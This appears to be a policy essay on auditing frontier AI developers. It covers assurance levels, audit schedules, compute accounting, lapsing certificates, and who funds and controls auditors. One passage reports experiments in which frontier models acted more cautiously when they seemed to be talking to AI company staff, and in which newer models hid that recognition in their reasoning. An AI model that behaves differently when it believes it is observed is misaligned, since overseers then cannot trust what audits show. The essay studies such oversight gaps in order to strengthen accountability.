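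Their reason is that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. A developer has many versions of its models, and its staff use some that have fewer restrictions. An auditor who examines only the public chatbot may find it well controlled and miss a riskier version inside the company. The chatbot may also be safe on its own but unsafe when a customer connects it to other software. And a company that protects its public service may still fail to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

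### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some unpublished documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policies; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff ignoring written policy; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
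| 2. Moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, training and computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; broken rules in the areas examined; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
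| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

In a limited-assurance audit, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For moderate assurance, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, asks staff how they really make release decisions, and confirms that customers are using the model the auditor examined.

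High assurance also requires the auditor to find out what the company has not disclosed. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can supply 876 million chip-hours a year, and its records account for 850 million. An undisclosed project could then have used at most 26 million chip-hours, and the auditor can work out how capable a model could be trained with that amount. This method works only if the auditor knows about all the chips.

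To provide very high assurance, auditors would assume that the company is trying to cheat. They would test samples of its hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think this level of assurance may eventually be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

For now, they recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers, with moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level is likely to detect deliberate fraud. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first limited-assurance audits. METR's 2026 review at Anthropic had several features of moderate assurance but covered only the speed of AI research.

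### How often to check

Repeating a limited-assurance audit for every monthly update would cost the developer $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. Each audit would take a few weeks, so it would finish at about the time the next update replaced the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. The behaviour and settings of a model in use can change on any day, so software would monitor them continuously.

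Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of checks should not depend only on the rate of change. Suppose faults in a model's settings arise 100 times as often as faults in governance, and checking for them costs a hundredth as much. If both kinds do equal harm while they last, the formula for the cheapest interval implies checking the settings 100 times as often as governance. If a governance fault does 100 times as much harm, the settings should be checked only ten times as often. A yearly review may therefore be too infrequent for a slow-changing part of the company that could cause a catastrophe.

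### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers can access the model, so that a certificate doesn't outlast the model it describes. If one of these conditions changes materially, the conclusion would no longer be current, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it until someone had reviewed the change.

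Deciding which changes are material is hard. Financial auditors often start from 5% of profit, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. With a very low threshold, monthly updates would keep most conclusions suspended and customers would learn to ignore the suspensions, while a high threshold could let small changes add up unnoticed. Comparing each version with the one the auditor tested, rather than with the previous month's, would help catch this buildup. If every update raises the rate of dangerous answers by 0.1 percentage points, no single update reaches a threshold of 0.5 points, but the total increase since the audited version reaches it after five updates.

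If a company loses its certificate whenever it reports a change, it has a reason not to report changes, so auditors need their own way to detect them. Researchers are developing software that sends a model standard prompts and looks for changes in a "fingerprint" of its answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, there has been little research on whether such software can reliably detect changes to a model's standing instructions or filters.

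A developer must also face consequences if it lets an audit conclusion lapse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. The developer would then lose government sales.

### Internal auditors, industry and government

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI developers. They argue that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about systems such as access controls last longer, and those about governance last longest. They recommend yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for models when the risk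 is high, and automatic checks for systems where possible.

Internal auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and they learn how people there really work. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough on its own. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. The two proposals complement each other, because internal auditors can check daily what outsiders could check only occasionally, and outsiders can repeat a random sample of those checks.

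Internal audit can still be too slow. Gomez and colleagues describe a "rapid" review as taking six to eight weeks. A developer that updates its model every month would replace the version under review before the review ended.

The developers' own association, Frontier Model Forum, takes a narrower view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's results, for example by rerunning tests that came out close to a danger threshold; testing the model with their own methods; and supplying expertise the company lacks, such as in biological weapons. But the developer decides when to involve assessors and how deeply they look, and they receive "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum leaves wider auditing out of its scope and does not argue against it, but its approach would leave developers as free to avoid an unwelcome assessment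 as they are now.

Government institutes don't need developers' money, and they can use secret information about weapons that private evaluators may lack. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff. But the institutes publish mainly about models and little about how companies make decisions. Developers also take part voluntarily, so government testing is not yet a compulsory routine check.

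In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, partly to verify that they were slowing their work on more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. This would come closer to high assurance than any review so far, at least in access.

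### A year of checks on an imagined developer

The schedule below is for a hypothetical developer that releases a new model every February and updates it in each of the other months. A separate filter blocks requests for help with weapons. The schedule combines the proposals with methods from other fields, and its numbers and deadlines are only illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Trigger | Examiner | If the check fails |
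|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get the version the auditor tested | Secret prompts sent from ordinary customer accounts | Every day | Outside auditor's software, then a person if it raises an alarm | The auditor suspends its conclusion if the developer cannot explain the change within two days |
| The filter covers every product | Test messages that the filter should block | Every day | Internal audit | The developer repairs the filter and reviews what got through |
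| An update has not weakened the model's refusals | 3,000 dangerous requests drawn at random from a private collection | Each monthly update | Safety team; the outside auditor repeats a random fifth | The update waits |
| A new model cannot help build a biological weapon | Expert tests of a version without safeguards | End of training, before staff can use the model | Outside evaluators and a government institute | Nobody uses the model until stronger safeguards pass a test |
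| The auditor knows about every large training run | Computing records, electricity use and chip purchases | Every six months | Outside auditor | The auditor withdraws its conclusions about the company |
| Managers follow the company's release rules | Random sample of decisions; private staff interviews | Every year | Outside auditor assigned by a public body | The board publishes a plan within 60 days, and the auditor checks that managers carry it out |
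| The company has fixed the cause of a serious incident | Logs, interviews and a repeat of the failure | Within a week of the incident | Outside auditor | The affected product stays offline |

The February model passes, and the auditor publishes a conclusion about misuse that holds only while the model cannot run programs on customers' computers. In April the developer adds that ability, and the conclusion lapses the same day, though the conclusion about governance still stands. The auditor needs three weeks to test the new feature. During that time, a hospital that may use only audited models keeps the March version.

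Suppose an engineer accidentally disconnects the filter from one product. A daily test message gets through the next morning, and the developer repairs the filter that day. By contrast, the gap in Anthropic's classifier lasted eleven months. But daily tests would miss a fault that affected only requests in Tamil if all the test messages were in English, so the internal auditors need to vary the messages.

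If the model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a monthly test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1% for requests like those in the collection. The outside auditor's 600 repeat tests mainly check whether the safety team reported its results honestly. If the team had reported 30 failures as refusals, the chance that the auditor's sample would miss all 30 is about one in 800. If the team had misreported only ten, the chance of missing them all is about one in nine.

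The daily prompts could easily cause too many false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, run every day, would raise about 18 a year even if nothing changed. If the auditor instead starts a new sequential test after each update, with a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole month, it should expect at most 0.6 false alarms a year.

The prompts come from ordinary accounts because a model may treat auditors differently. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes experiments by the non-profit Transluce in which frontier models behaved differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to. They tended to be more cautious with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.

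Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample work that a model does without detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen, so the audit schedule still needs staged tests.

The check on training runs is probably the weakest in the schedule, because the developer supplies most of the records and an auditor working at moderate assurance cannot prove they are complete.

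### Immature standards and false reassurance

There is still no agreement on what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer should include. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

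Auditors could start by checking whether a company keeps its own promises, but only if those promises are precise. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague. An auditor can verify that a filter blocks 99.9% of the requests in a given collection, but not that it is "robust". Requiring precise claims would be useful even before people agree on how safe a model should be.

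Setting detailed standards too early can also do harm. Developers may train their models to pass a fixed list of tests, and the list may be out of date within months. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the goals of an audit, letting auditors choose the methods, and creating a body to inspect the auditors, as the United States did after Enron. But a company can gain more by choosing a lenient auditor when auditors have more freedom.

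A favourable report may also make people trust a company too much. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator agrees to examine only part of a system, and customers take the result as an endorsement of all of it. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level and what the auditor left out. This would help expert buyers, but most of the public will never read the report.

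The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A law that shielded audited companies from lawsuits could have this effect. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit. They are right, because victims could no longer threaten to sue and would get little in exchange.

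### Secrecy and security

Much of the information that auditors want to see is also valuable to thieves. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. Each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them, and stolen weights could do far more damage than leaked financial accounts.

However, many checks do not require such access. For example, Gomez and colleagues consider organisation charts and policies low-risk, though these show only what a company intends to do. For more sensitive material, auditors can work on the company's premises, using computers that record their activity. When Apollo Research, a British evaluator, looked for deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models, OpenAI let it read a limited amount of the models' internal reasoning for a limited time.

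Cryptography may eventually make it easier to inspect AI models while protecting company secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it. These proofs still take too much computing to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company, but only on small systems that customers do not use.

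The company's control over what auditors publish is a harder problem. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some details would help attackers. But the company should not make the final decision, and Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redactions. They also want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company.

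### Scarce auditors and small firms

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and those people could earn much more by building models. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the skills.

The shortage of assessors may be less serious than it sounds for a few large developers. METR's 2026 review at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. A hundred assessors working 44 weeks a year could do about 160 reviews of that size. But the review covered only one question, and an expert on AI research may know little about biological weapons or computer security. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover the industry at the lower levels but could not yet meet demand for the highest.

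Audits cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $300,000 audit takes 0.06% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 6% for one that earns $5 million. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this cost might lead small start-ups to abandon a product launch. Their proposal covers only developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and a small firm that builds on another developer's model could rely partly on that developer's audit. This spares most small firms, but not a small laboratory that trains a very capable model of its own. Exempting such a laboratory because of its size would be a mistake, because its model could be as dangerous as a large company's. A levy on the whole industry could pay for its audit.

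### Who pays the auditor and who controls the system

Developers usually choose their assessors and sometimes pay them, which made auditors less honest in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as other sources of money, but they recommend further research before choosing one. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but mainly of losses they would cover, and a catastrophe could far exceed any policy's limit. A fund that also assigns the auditors is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

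The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an independent body to accredit assessors and provide funding. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a law that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Being hired is itself a financial tie, so the more important part of the plan is a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which is meant to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

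Assessors who take no money from a developer may still need its permission to see internal information. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the non-profit Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. Losing them would threaten the existence of an organisation that mainly reviews companies' private documents, unless the law guaranteed its access.

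Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to see its staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Krywko that Amodei's plan was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, so the arrangement is possible, but those inspectors work for the government. Moving AI evaluators to a different company every year or two would reduce the risk, though each would need time to learn how the new company works.

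Governments could avoid the problem of pay by doing all the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues object that most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that one institution would gain too much power over AI. A government that audited every developer could go easy on companies that supported it. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with several governments appointing the supervisory board. But financial audit has a similar arrangement, and political pressure may have weakened its supervisor in 2025. It would be safer for a government institute to also repeat a random sample of the private audits, so that neither side has to take the other's work on trust.

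Many participants in this debate would profit from more audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, as the article discloses. Contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and an AI insurance company. Brundage's own organisation, AVERI, belongs to an association of AI evaluators. The think tank interface cites an estimate that the market for AI assurance will reach $276 billion a year by 2030. That figure deserves caution because it comes from a field with much to gain.

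Developers have the opposite interest because audits cost them money and can delay a release. This may help explain the Frontier Model Forum's narrower view. An argument can be right even if it serves the interests of the people making it, but admissions against their interests deserve more weight. Brundage and colleagues make such an admission when they say that the two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible, since many of their organisations could earn money by offering them.
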